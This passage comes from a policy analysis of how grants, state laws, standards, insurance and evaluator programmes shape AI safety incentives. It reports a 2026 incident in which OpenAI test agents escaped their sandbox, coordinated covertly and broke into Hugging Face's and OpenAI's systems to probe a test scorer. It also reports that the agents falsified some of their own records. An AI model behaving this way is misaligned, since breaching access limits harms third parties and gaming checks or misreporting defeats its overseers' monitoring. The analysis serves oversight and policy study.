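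Part of Bonta's case is that OpenAI's promises about safety were deceptive. If a court agrees, developers could face liability for breaking a published safety policy, even without a law about such policies. That would give other developers more reason to keep their promises, but also to promise less.

### What companies have changed

The clearest changes so far are in the safety documents developers publish. In December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework written for the law. Meta's fuller safety framework may also have been a response to the new laws. Both companies already had safety policies, so it's hard to say how much their conduct changed.

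Anthropic kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document, separate from its legal framework, and two months later dropped the policy's pledge to pause. SB 53 would probably not have prevented this even if the pledge had been in the legal framework, because the law lets a developer weaken its framework as long as it publishes the new version and explains why.

Developers can also dispute what their frameworks mean. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog that had supported SB 53, accused OpenAI of violating it by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that OpenAI's framework required. OpenAI denied this and argued that the requirement applied only to models that could also act on their own for long periods. The Midas Project found the possible violation by reading public documents, which would have been much harder before developers had to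 publish them.

There is less evidence that the laws have affected releases or driven developers out of a market. Anthropic did not cite a legal duty when it postponed training its next frontier model. Matt Schruers, head of a technology trade association, has warned that conflicting state rules could lead some services to leave states where compliance is too difficult (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). His warning was a prediction about state technology rules in general.

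Wiener himself said in a February 2026 talk that it was too early to judge SB 53, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). The state's first yearly summary of safety incidents is due on 1 January 2027. It will combine and anonymise the reports, so customers won't be able to use it to avoid a careless developer.

### Do the laws add anything, and who should get the credit?

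Some critics say that these laws only write down what leading developers already do. Anthropic more or less agreed in its letter supporting SB 53, writing that the bill would formalise practices that it and several rivals already follow. It also gave the best answer to the criticism, arguing that without a law, competition could push developers to cut back on safety and disclosure. A law that requires current practice can therefore matter later, when a developer would otherwise abandon it. This argument is convincing for disclosure but weaker for safety itself, as Anthropic showed by dropping its pledge five months after Newsom signed the bill.

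Another complaint is that regulation favours large companies. Reason's *Leaving AI Regulation to the States Could Strangle AI* (2025) argues that companies with big legal departments can handle many different state rules while startups cannot, and it suggests that this is why Anthropic wants regulation. The argument is partly persuasive for the roughly 100 AI measures that states had passed by mid-2025, many of which apply to small firms. It applies poorly to SB 53, which exempts startups with revenue below $500 million from most of its duties. Google, Meta and OpenAI also opposed SB 1047 in 2024, so large developers may not have seen such laws as an advantage.

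Trade associations made almost the opposite complaint about SB 53, saying it was too lenient on small developers. They pointed to DeepSeek, the Chinese company, as proof that a small firm can build a powerful model. The associations had an interest in spreading the burden, but Newsom's experts had made the same point. The revenue threshold protects startups but leaves some of a large developer's competitors outside the main rules, so SB 53 only partly puts competitors under the same rules.

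Grants helped to produce some of the laws, so it can also be misleading to ask whether grants or laws do more to change incentives. Two of the three sponsors of SB 53 were grant-funded groups, so funders deserve some credit for the law, but they share it with Wiener, Newsom, the unions and Anthropic. A fairer estimate than all or none of the credit is the law's effect multiplied by how much the funded groups raised its chance of passing. If, purely for illustration, they raised it from 50 to 60 percent, they would deserve credit for a tenth of the law's effect. If a developer had a 10 percent chance of being caught and fined $1 million, the law would add $100,000 to the expected cost of a violation, and the grants would account for $10,000 of that.

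The same arithmetic suggests that funders should pay more attention to a bill's contents than to its chance of passing. The late amendment that cut SB 53's maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million removed nine-tenths of the expected fine for every large developer in the state. A group that blocked the amendment would have raised the expected fine more than one that raised the weaker bill's chance of passing from 50 to 100 percent.

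## Deployers: assurance grants, standards and insurance

Most organisations that use AI did not build it. A bank or hospital usually rents a model or buys a product that contains one, and can't retrain the model when the product makes mistakes. The bank or hospital can test the product on its own cases, have staff check the results, negotiate over who pays for errors, buy insurance, or stop using the product. These options cost far less than training a frontier model, so a modest grant could matter more to a deployer than to Anthropic or OpenAI.

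Deployers also suffer directly from everyday accidents. If a hospital acts on an AI's false summary of a patient's notes, the patient may sue the hospital, while the developer risks losing one customer among thousands. The hospital therefore has a reason to pay for safety without any grant or AI law, as the travel agencies do in Tsoy's model. But deployers count only their own losses. A bank that wrongly refuses a mortgage loses some interest, while the applicant may lose the chance to buy a house.

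### What testing is worth to a deployer

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a firm can pay $150,000 a year to test an AI product, and that testing cuts the yearly chance of a $10 million loss from 2 percent to 1 percent. Testing then saves the firm an average of $100,000 a year (1 percent of $10 million), which is $50,000 less than it costs. The table shows what changes this result. In the rows with insurance, the insurer charges the same premium whether or not the firm tests.

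| Situation | Cost of testing | Firm's expected saving | Net gain from testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | $150,000 | $100,000 | −$50,000 |
| A free grant-funded tool halves the cost | $75,000 | $100,000 | +$25,000 |
| New liability doubles the loss | $150,000 | $200,000 | +$50,000 |
| Insurance pays 80% of the loss | $150,000 | $20,000 | −$130,000 |
| Insurance and the free tool | $75,000 | $20,000 | −$55,000 |
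| Insurance, the free tool and doubled liability | $75,000 | $40,000 | −$35,000 |

Even when the tool is free, a firm has to pay staff to run the tests and act on the results. If that costs $75,000, testing is worthwhile for an uninsured firm, which gets the full $100,000 benefit. An insured firm bears only $2 million of the loss, so it gets $20,000 of the benefit and the insurer gets the other $80,000.

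The number of users would be a poor measure of what the grant achieved, because many firms could download the tool without changing their decision about whether to test. An uninsured firm that could lose more than $15 million would test anyway, and the tool only saves it money. One that could lose less than $7.5 million wouldn't test even with the tool. The grant changes what a firm does only if its potential loss is between those two figures. If insurance covers 80 percent of the loss at a flat premium, the range rises to $37.5–75 million, where there are probably fewer firms.

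A contract in which the supplier promises to pay for the deployer's losses weakens the deployer's incentive in the same way. But it also gives a reason to improve the product to the supplier, who can do so, unlike an insurer. A Colorado law passed in May 2026 voids contract clauses that would compensate a company for its own discriminatory use of automated decisions, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). A lender, for example, can't pass that loss to its software supplier, so it still has a reason to check how it uses the software.

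### British grants for assurance

Assurance means measuring and checking whether an AI system is trustworthy. In September 2025 the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) announced an £11 million fund for new assurance methods. DSIT's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) said the first round would open for applications in spring 2026.

Most of the UK's £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund may have gone to one public laboratory. In January 2026 the government announced £10.5 million for a Centre for AI Measurement at the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), which maintains the country's measurement standards. Horton (2026), in *NPL to lead new Centre for AI Measurement*, describes the centre as a central pillar of the fund, and ITPro's *What the UK's new Centre for AI Measurement means for the future* reports that it forms part of the £11 million. If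 the whole £10.5 million came from the fund, £500,000 was left for other recipients. At the end of July, the OECD's *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026) still listed the fund as active, with £11 million to issue and no named recipients.

The contract notice, copied in Stotles' *Centre for AI Measurement*, lists four tasks for the laboratory: speeding up the creation of testing tools, researching good practice, helping companies develop and check assurance products, and sharing what it learns. An agreed way to measure how often a system fails would work like the free tool in the example, and competing assurance firms could all use it. But the research is meant to focus on highly capable systems, so it may not help a bank much with its loan-screening software. Like the Systemic AI Safety Grants, the centre supplies methods that no deployer has to adopt.

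Britain already has a private market for this work. DSIT counted 524 companies in it and estimated that they added £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024, about 90 times the size of the fund. A grant for ordinary testing products would therefore partly replace money that companies already spend.

DSIT had more serious doubts about quality. None of the existing AI assurance certifications came from an organisation accredited by UKAS, the UK's national accreditation body. DSIT also cites a World Privacy Forum report suggesting that as many as 38 percent of AI governance tools may use measures that could cause harm. Quality matters as much as price to a deployer. If a weak test cut the chance of a loss only from 2 percent to 1.8 percent, it would save the firm $20,000, a fifth of what a good test saves. A customer who can't tell a weak test from a good one has little reason to pay extra for the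 good one.

DSIT's main approach is to build an assurance profession. Computer Weekly reports that BCS, the chartered institute for IT, leads a new consortium that will work on ethics, skills and the information assessors need. BCS had earlier called for assurance professionals to register, so it is not neutral on registration. DSIT considered certifying methods and accrediting firms instead, but thought the market too immature and worried that a certificate would suggest agreement on best practice that did not exist.

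Better-trained assessors would make testing more useful, but wouldn't penalise a deployer that skipped it. DSIT had also planned to raise demand directly, with an online platform and a toolkit for small companies, which could help firms that underestimate their risks. A firm that has correctly calculated that testing isn't worth the cost will test only if the price falls or it stands to lose more by not testing.

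### ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework

A deployer that can't judge an AI supplier's safety work may ask for a certificate. The main one is for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines an organisation uses to control its AI. The organisation must assess risks and, where a system could seriously harm people, its effects on them, then check whether its controls work and improve them. According to *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026), certification is voluntary and usually lasts three years, with annual audits.

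The AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is a free document that covers similar topics. It groups the work under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. NIST doesn't certify anyone, so a company can say it follows the framework without being audited. There is also no register for counting its users.

Certified organisations should be easier to count, but accredited certification to ISO/IEC 42001 began only in 2024–2025, and *LAAF* (2026) describes the evidence on adoption as thin. The international count of certificates for 2024, reproduced in Global STD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025), covers 16 standards but not ISO/IEC 42001. It lists 96,709 certificates for ISO/IEC 27001, the equivalent standard for information security, which was then almost two decades old. ISO now draws its yearly count from a global database of accredited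 certificates, so later counts may include the AI standard.

*TVS Sidekick* (2025), a case study of an AI assistant at the British logistics company TVS SCS UK, suggests why some firms will find the AI standard cheap to adopt. The company already had formal systems for information security, quality, health and safety, business continuity and the environment. It began by matching the new requirements to those systems, and it reused existing processes for data and cybersecurity. It could do this because the AI standard has the same structure as the standards for those systems. A small firm with no such systems would have to create them first.

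Expense has kept many firms out of a certification scheme before, according to a 2021 Qualtrics survey that DSIT cites. The survey covered the Common Criteria, a scheme for certifying cybersecurity products, where approval took six months to a year on average. It concerns firms' actual experience of certification, but DSIT's summary gives no sample size or question wording. A firm selling a security product also wants a certificate for different reasons than a hospital using a chatbot does.

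Critics of management standards complain that a certificate proves only good paperwork, and they are right about what the audit covers. *CEDAR-42001* (2026), which proposes a way to add technical findings to these audits, notes that conformity with the standard does not certify a deployed system as safe or secure. An auditor can confirm that a robotaxi company has a procedure for assessing risks without knowing whether its cars will stop for a pedestrian. Other schemes assess the product. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) describes a catalogue from the German research organisation Fraunhofer for assessing one system step by step, covering properties such as reliability and security.

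Paperwork can still help. A firm that has to list its AI systems may discover one that nobody was supervising. When something goes wrong, a named person is harder to excuse than a team. A claimant can also use a written risk assessment to show that managers knew about a risk they ignored.

The certificate may be worth money even if it prevents no accidents. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats it as evidence of due care in a negligence lawsuit. If that evidence reduced the example firm's loss from $10 million to $8 million, the certificate would save the firm an average of $40,000 a year at a 2 percent chance of an accident. It would also reduce the value of testing from $100,000 to $80,000, because accidents would cost the firm less. Testing with the free tool would still be just worthwhile, but a certificate that halved the loss would make testing unprofitable again.

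A study could settle how much the objection matters by comparing accidents at certified firms with those at similar firms that were refused a certificate or hadn't yet applied. Comparing all certified firms with all others would mislead, since careful firms are more likely to want a certificate.

### Legal protection in Texas and Colorado

A legislature can make a voluntary standard more valuable by giving legal protection to firms that follow it. Texas has done this since 1 January 2026, but only in narrow circumstances. The Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025) protects a company that discovers its own violation through an internal review, provided that it substantially complies with NIST's guide to generative AI or another recognised framework. Following a framework is not enough on its own, and a company that finds its violation through testing is protected without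 following one. *Texas Legislature Passes Comprehensive AI Bill*, a summary by the law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon, gives the same interpretation of the clause.

This is a good design in principle, because it rewards a firm for examining its models. But most of the law's bans cover only deliberate conduct. The ban on discrimination, for example, requires intent, which unequal results alone don't prove. A bank that never examined its biased model might not have broken this law, so it has little need for the protection.

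The fines are modest too. A violation that can't be corrected costs $80,000 to $200,000, so cutting its likelihood by one percentage point is worth at most $2,000 a year. Continuing violations can cost up to $40,000 a day, but it would take 250 days at that rate to reach the $10 million in the example. A firm also pays no fine if it corrects the violation within 60 days of the attorney general's notice.

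Colorado's 2024 AI law went further. It required reasonable care from deployers in important decisions about people, such as hiring and lending, and offered legal protection to those that followed the NIST framework or ISO/IEC 42001. The state replaced the law in May 2026, before it had taken effect, following delays, a lawsuit from xAI and an intervention by the US Justice Department. National Law Review's *Colorado's SB 26-189* (2026) notes that the replacement removed the protection. Companies that had adopted a framework partly for that protection lost it before they could use it.

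Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* argues that the loss matters less than it appears to, partly because the state also removed the duty of care, so firms no longer need a defence against breaching it. Mondaq's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing And Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* argues that businesses will probably keep using frameworks to show reasonable care and to explain AI-assisted decisions to customers. That is plausible for a large bank that already expects discrimination claims, but the prediction comes from lawyers who also advise on such frameworks.

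The new duties, which begin on 1 January 2027, concern customers more directly. Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) requires deployers to tell people when they use the technology, explain an unfavourable decision within 30 days and offer human review. The fine can reach $20,000 per violation. If each applicant counts as a separate violation, a lender that fails to notify 500 of them could owe $10 million. That would give it a strong reason to send the notices and record its decisions, but a weaker one to test whether the decisions were right. As in Texas, firms usually get 60 days to correct a violation first, although Colorado ends this correction period in 2030.

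The NIST framework is itself government-funded safety work, and any firm can download it. Texas law attaches a financial benefit to using it, but a later legislature can easily remove such a benefit, as happened in Colorado.

### Insurers withdraw cover

An ordinary liability policy might once have paid for an AI accident simply because nobody had thought to exclude it. Insurers call this silent cover. Since January 2026 they have had standard wording with which to end it, from the Insurance Services Office, an American company that writes model policies and is unrelated to the standards body ISO. Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, from an association of insurance agents, describes three optional exclusions:

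- one removes general liability cover for injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising from generative AI
- one removes only personal and advertising injury, a category that includes defamation
- one applies to policies covering products and completed work.

Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025) applies the second exclusion to any such injury "arising out of" generative AI, with no exception for a firm that tested its system. The insurer W. R. Berkley has a broader exclusion that applies to any use, deployment or development of AI.

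With an exclusion, the firm in the example bears the whole $10 million loss. Testing is then worth $100,000 to it again, and the free tool makes testing worthwhile. The exclusion could therefore improve safety, but a company that can't afford the risk may give up a useful product. A company with only $3 million in assets can't pay the full $10 million, so it gains at most $30,000 a year from testing, less than the $75,000 that testing costs with the free tool. A company that hasn't noticed the new clause in its policy won't change anything until it makes a claim.

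It is unclear how many insurers have adopted the exclusions. George Lewin-Smith, co-founder of the insurance startup Testudo, predicted that 95 percent would do so immediately, but his company sells cover to firms that lose it. Insurance News' *Industry moves to carve out silent AI risks* reports that commercial insurers have moved from discussing exclusions to implementing them, but gives no count. The law firm Fenwick compares this shift with cyber insurance, where insurers first excluded losses that old policies had covered by accident and then sold separate cover.

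Companies including Testudo, Armilla and Munich Re are also starting to offer separate AI cover. Its effect on safety depends on how insurers set the premium. For the insured firm with the free tool, testing costs $75,000 and saves $20,000, so the firm needs a discount of more than $55,000 to make testing worthwhile. The insurer expects testing to save it $80,000 in claims, so any discount between $55,000 and $80,000 leaves both better off. Without the tool, the firm would need a $130,000 discount, which is more than the insurer would save. A grant that makes testing cheaper can therefore make it profitable for insurers to offer a large enough discount.

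To offer the discount, the insurer must know whether the firm tested and whether testing reduces claims. A certificate for ISO/IEC 42001 is easy to check, but it covers the organisation's routines, so it may not predict claims well. A technical test of the product would probably predict claims better but cost more to verify. New AI insurers also have few past claims to calculate a discount from. Grant-funded research could help by collecting anonymised accident data.

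The trade body techUK reports in *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* that insurers are already factoring assurance into decisions about cover, and that procurement teams are beginning to put AI governance into contracts. If so, a deployer that skips assurance may pay more or lose business. However, techUK leads the assurance consortium's industry advisory group and has an interest in the market's growth. Testudo, by contrast, advertised cover without "invasive, time-consuming audits" when it was planning its launch. That will appeal to customers, but it will weaken their reason to test unless Testudo finds another way to recognise careful firms.

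### The postponed European duties

The strongest measure for deployers will probably be the EU's AI Act, which has separate rules for high-risk uses such as hiring, credit scoring and medical devices. Deployers will have to follow the supplier's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it and keep its logs for at least six months. Public bodies, lenders and some insurers will also have to assess the system's effects on people's rights before they start using it. The maximum fine is the same as for model providers, except that for a small company it is the lower of €15 million and 3 percent of revenue.

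The EU postponed these duties through a package called the Digital Omnibus, a few days before the first were due. The change took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review. Rules for uses such as hiring and credit scoring moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and rules for AI in regulated products such as medical devices moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. A lender that would spend $150,000 a year on compliance only because of the Act saves $200,000 by waiting 16 months. A hospital that wants to prevent accidents for its own reasons gains much less from waiting.

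Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. The European Commission had asked for them by April 2025, but the European standards bodies were still drafting them in autumn 2026, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*. Once the EU recognises these standards, authorities will presume that systems that meet them comply with the matching legal requirements. Certification to ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't carry that presumption. But some of the European standards will adapt international ones, so a certified company will already have done much of the work of meeting them.

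The presumption mainly helps suppliers of high-risk systems, but the missing standards affect deployers as well. A hospital can't yet ask a supplier to show that its product meets the standards. If the hospital writes its own requirements into a contract now, it may have to renegotiate later. So waiting can make sense even for a buyer that intends to comply. Grants that paid for experts to help finish the standards would shorten the wait for every buyer.

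It is unclear whether deployers slowed their preparations after the delay. They had a clear incentive to do so, but it appeared gradually. The Commission proposed the change in November 2025, EU bodies reached a political agreement in May 2026, and the law changed in July. A firm could have stopped work at any of those points, so comparing the months before and after July would miss firms that stopped earlier. Some firms will also have continued because of customers' demands or existing contracts.

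Certificate counts could partly test whether European firms wanted ISO/IEC 42001 mainly to prepare for the Act. If they did, new certificates should have grown more slowly in Europe than elsewhere after November 2025. If growth stayed the same, customers or insurers were probably the stronger motive. A survey could add what certificates miss, but it would have to ask the same deployers each year what they spent on testing, which customer, insurer or law had required it, and what they had cancelled since the delay. Asking managers whether they "take AI safety seriously" would be useless.

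## The July 2026 Hugging Face incident as a cause of change

An accident can change companies' expected losses before any grant, standard or law does. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents, which are systems that take actions on a computer by themselves, and the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Developers changed some practices within weeks, and two grant-funded groups investigated the break-in.

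OpenAI was running a hard test of AI agents' hacking ability and intended each agent to work alone, without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents found ways to communicate with each other and reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face's systems and parts of OpenAI's own. They obtained limited private data from Hugging Face. About 1,200 agents used the unauthorised communication channel, and roughly 700 joined the attack, which no person had ordered.

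Hugging Face disclosed a breach on 16 July. OpenAI connected the breach to its own agents on 20 July, a week after the worst of the attack, and said so publicly the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed several earlier signs. In late May, for example, an OpenAI team had seen an agent use the channel and reach the internet, but the managers who handled a related security problem in July did not know how important this was.

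OpenAI already had software that monitors a model's written reasoning, but it wasn't running during these tests. The company estimates that the software's current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. Since the software already existed, OpenAI had probably underestimated the chance of an accident rather than found the precaution too expensive.

### What developers did, and their other reasons for doing it

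The table lists the main responses and the most likely rival explanation for each. OpenAI gave the dates of its August pauses in *Path to Astra*, and Anthropic described its own in a post on 31 August. The Press Trust of India reported OpenAI's September pause, and Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report about the shelved model.

| Date in 2026 | Response | Rival explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 18 August | OpenAI says it has paused some training of its latest models for two weeks; its largest planned run waits until 28 August | Its next model, Astra, might be exceptionally good at hacking |
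| 31 August | Anthropic says it has halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused riskier training for several weeks | Its own models had breached three organisations |
| 12 September | Anthropic, then OpenAI, promises to admit outside evaluators | Researchers had left Anthropic with public warnings |
| By 25 September | OpenAI pauses most other work in which its most capable models use tools | Another agent had got around internet restrictions on 20 September |
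| 28 September | News that OpenAI has shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits |
| November | Anthropic delays training its next model and moves over 100 more employees to safety projects | Amodei said no incident had prompted this |

The best evidence that the incident itself changed OpenAI's conduct is its new monitoring rules, which correct the particular failures that let the attack continue. OpenAI now monitors the written reasoning of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, whenever they use tools in training or tests. After the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

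The August pause is harder to attribute to the incident. OpenAI says it strengthened its safeguards because of the incident and, "separately", because of what Astra could do. On 7 August, according to Reuters, OpenAI had said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the most dangerous level in the company's safety policy. OpenAI might therefore have paused some work even if the July tests had gone as planned.

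Other incidents also gave developers reasons to act. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which OpenAI published the day before it admitted the Hugging Face breach, describes suspending internal access to a different model after failures that OpenAI's tests had missed. Anthropic disclosed its three breaches on 30 July, and some dated back to April. Those breaches explain the halted tests more directly than OpenAI's incident, although OpenAI's admission nine days earlier may have led Anthropic to check its records more closely or disclose sooner.

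Government inquiries are partly a result of the incident and partly a rival explanation for changes in the industry's incentives. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) links the summer's breaches to tougher federal enforcement, including an investigation of several AI companies by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency. But Axios reported in September that the FTC investigation began before OpenAI disclosed its role in the incident. Senator Josh Hawley opened his inquiry because of the breach, and California's lawsuit against OpenAI also concerns it. In those two cases, the incident made carelessness riskier by drawing in the authorities.

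Stock market listings may also have mattered. A company about to sell shares loses more from a scandal and gains more from looking responsible. That could help explain Anthropic's promises in September, two months before it listed. It explains less well OpenAI's pauses, which OpenAI said had significantly delayed its research and cost it money.

The incident was probably the main cause of OpenAI's new monitoring and one of several causes of the pledges. OpenAI's September pause and the shelved release had more immediate triggers, but OpenAI might have tolerated the behaviour that triggered them before July. The August pause was short. The largest training run resumed two days after OpenAI published its findings, and Astra began reaching customers on 3 September.

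### What METR and Redwood Research added

METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep untrustworthy AI systems under control, started work at OpenAI on 29 July, eight days after the company admitted its role. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) came out on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's findings. The investigators spent six days on site and received more than 70,000 of the agents' messages and files, and about 1,300 records of what individual agents did and wrote in their reasoning.

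The most useful finding by Wijk and colleagues was that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because they wrongly expected it to check whether they had reached the answers honestly. Many people had assumed that the agents wanted to steal the answers to the test, but the agents had worked out how to produce them within hours of finding each other. Hiding the answers better would therefore not have removed the main motive. The researchers also found that agents had made small falsifications in about 7 percent of the records examined, so a developer that relied on agents' own records could miss some of what they did.

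OpenAI's account also covers the motive but puts more weight on agents looking for solutions online. OpenAI drew partly on the outside investigation, as it had said in July it would (OpenAI, 2026), so comparing the two published accounts doesn't show how much OpenAI would have worked out alone. An early draft of OpenAI's report, written before the visits, would show what the investigators changed.

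In some ways OpenAI's report revealed more about the company's failings than the report by Wijk and colleagues did. It covered the missed warnings in May, the later attack on OpenAI's own network and the company's planned fixes, which Wijk and colleagues had to leave out under the scope they had agreed with OpenAI. But OpenAI still did not publish the instructions it had given the agents (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

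OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the investigators' report. The investigators wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted. METR took no fee but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. The team needed AI agents to analyse so much material, and described them as often unreliable.

Wijk and colleagues say in a footnote that they knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents, and that this affected some judgement calls in drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions. Because they had grants, they did not need OpenAI's money, but they would still need a developer's invitation for their next investigation.

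Without METR and Redwood, the public would still have learned the main facts, because Hugging Face had published a technical account on 29 July and the security firm CrowdStrike was helping OpenAI check its own account. But there would probably have been no outside examination of the agents' reasoning by people with no contract from OpenAI. Few groups could have done this at a week's notice. METR had recently done something similar in its pilot with four developers. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) says that each developer had given METR access to its most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning.

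It is harder to show that anyone outside OpenAI acted on the findings. OpenAI's August pause came before publication, though the investigators had already given the company private reports. The Decoder reports that METR used the attention to argue that developers should log such incidents and let independent researchers investigate the worst. The clearest later decision came from a funder, Coefficient Giving, whose staff recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood to expand. Coefficient Giving mentions the investigation in describing the recommendation but does not say it was the reason, and the money does not create a new penalty for any developer.

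### Evaluators inside the companies

Before the incident, outside evaluators mostly tested models shortly before release. OpenAI had allowed this since GPT-4 and had widened the range of tests by GPT-5. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo benefits from demand for outside testing, but one of the main models involved was never meant for release, which supports its argument.

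On 12 September Amodei promised to let evaluators work inside Anthropic with access like an employee's. Altman promised the same at OpenAI. The table shows what followed.

| Evaluator | Developer | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Employee-like access; METR will publish its risk assessments |
| Accenture | Anthropic | Anthropic pays for the work |
| METR | OpenAI | Access agreed with OpenAI; narrower scope than METR had proposed |
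| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Four months; OpenAI can withhold some information and approves staff contacts |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Six weeks; reviews OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | "Deep access" to study models' inner workings |

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR's access had begun. It also named SecureBio as an evaluator and said Anthropic was talking to others, including Hugging Face. A month later, on 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named its four groups. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the terms of one pilot.

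Critics say OpenAI's programme falls well short of Altman's promise. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale. She said that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's staff, they must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that Transluce can see only approved models and documents. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.)

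OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to work more closely with them over time. These are reasonable points about a pilot, but the restriction on conversations matters more here than it might elsewhere, because in May the warning signs had reached some OpenAI employees but not the managers who needed them. An evaluator who could talk freely to staff might have discovered this.

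Employees may also be reluctant to talk. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three people in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One of the two said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

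It is also unclear who should pay for these arrangements. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic pays Accenture directly but has discussed pilots in which nonprofits would use their own funding. Grants would then cover a cost that a developer with tens of billions of dollars in revenue could easily afford. Funders may accept this because an evaluator that the developer doesn't pay can criticise it more freely. Accenture, by contrast, is paid by Anthropic and also runs a joint business group with it. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

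A common pool could avoid both problems. If every frontier developer had to pay into it and an outside body chose the evaluators, no developer could punish a critical report by withholding a fee, and funders could spend their money elsewhere. Developers would still control evaluators' access unless a law required them to grant it.

Even limited access can have wider effects. NPR reports that METR's November assessment of how much AI had sped up Anthropic's development work raised concern in the field, and that some people are calling for new regulation. If a legislature responded, findings from one company could change what every developer has to do. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) rightly warns that the programmes may achieve little if developers ignore evaluators' findings, since there is currently no set penalty for doing so.

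### The White House Accord

On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The document is one page long, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Each company promises four layers of control:

- monitoring during training and use, covering biological, chemical and cyber dangers, and including measures to stop models from hacking or gaining unintended access to other systems
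- an internal team that checks whether this monitoring works and fixes faults
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that reviews the audits and makes sure the company acts on them.

The accord's first promise closely matches what went wrong in July. The third resembles what evaluators had been requesting and what Amodei had pledged 17 days earlier. Grant-funded groups may have made outside evaluation look practical by already doing it, but nothing in the accord's text shows that a particular grant led to the third promise.

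The accord has no enforcement mechanism. Trump called it "morally binding", and Gan's model predicts that it will not slow the race. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that Washington was considering giving it legal force. By early December the companies had instead agreed to a timetable. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives the dates from a White House statement:

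| Deadline | What the companies said they would do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce how they will introduce the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Set minimum internal standards and aim to have the board committee meet |

Outsiders can use these deadlines to check whether a company has hired an auditor, but not whether the auditor can see anything important. Each company sets its own minimum standards, and the White House statement mentions no consequence for missing a deadline.

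A voluntary standard can also give a company an easier promise to keep. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, notes that OpenAI presented its November programme as meeting its commitments under the accord and did not mention Altman's earlier pledge of employee-like access. He thinks the programme may well satisfy the accord and is pleased that it exists, but he sees it as a retreat from the pledge.

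Existing laws could still make breaking the accord riskier. The FTC is examining whether AI companies have engaged in unfair or deceptive practices, and it might have a case against a company that signed the accord, advertised its audits and then skipped them. A separate federal task force, the Super Intelligence Force, is considering how liability laws apply to AI and is due to report around the start of February 2027. Until the FTC or the task force acts, a signatory that breaks the accord risks mainly embarrassment.

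### Should funders try to prevent the next warning?

In September 2026, one writer on an online forum made a two-part argument about what the incident means for people who fund safety work. The first part starts from displacement, as in Tsoy's model, and adds that an incident makes more safety work commercially worthwhile. Companies then start paying for work they used to neglect, so grants for that work achieve less than before.

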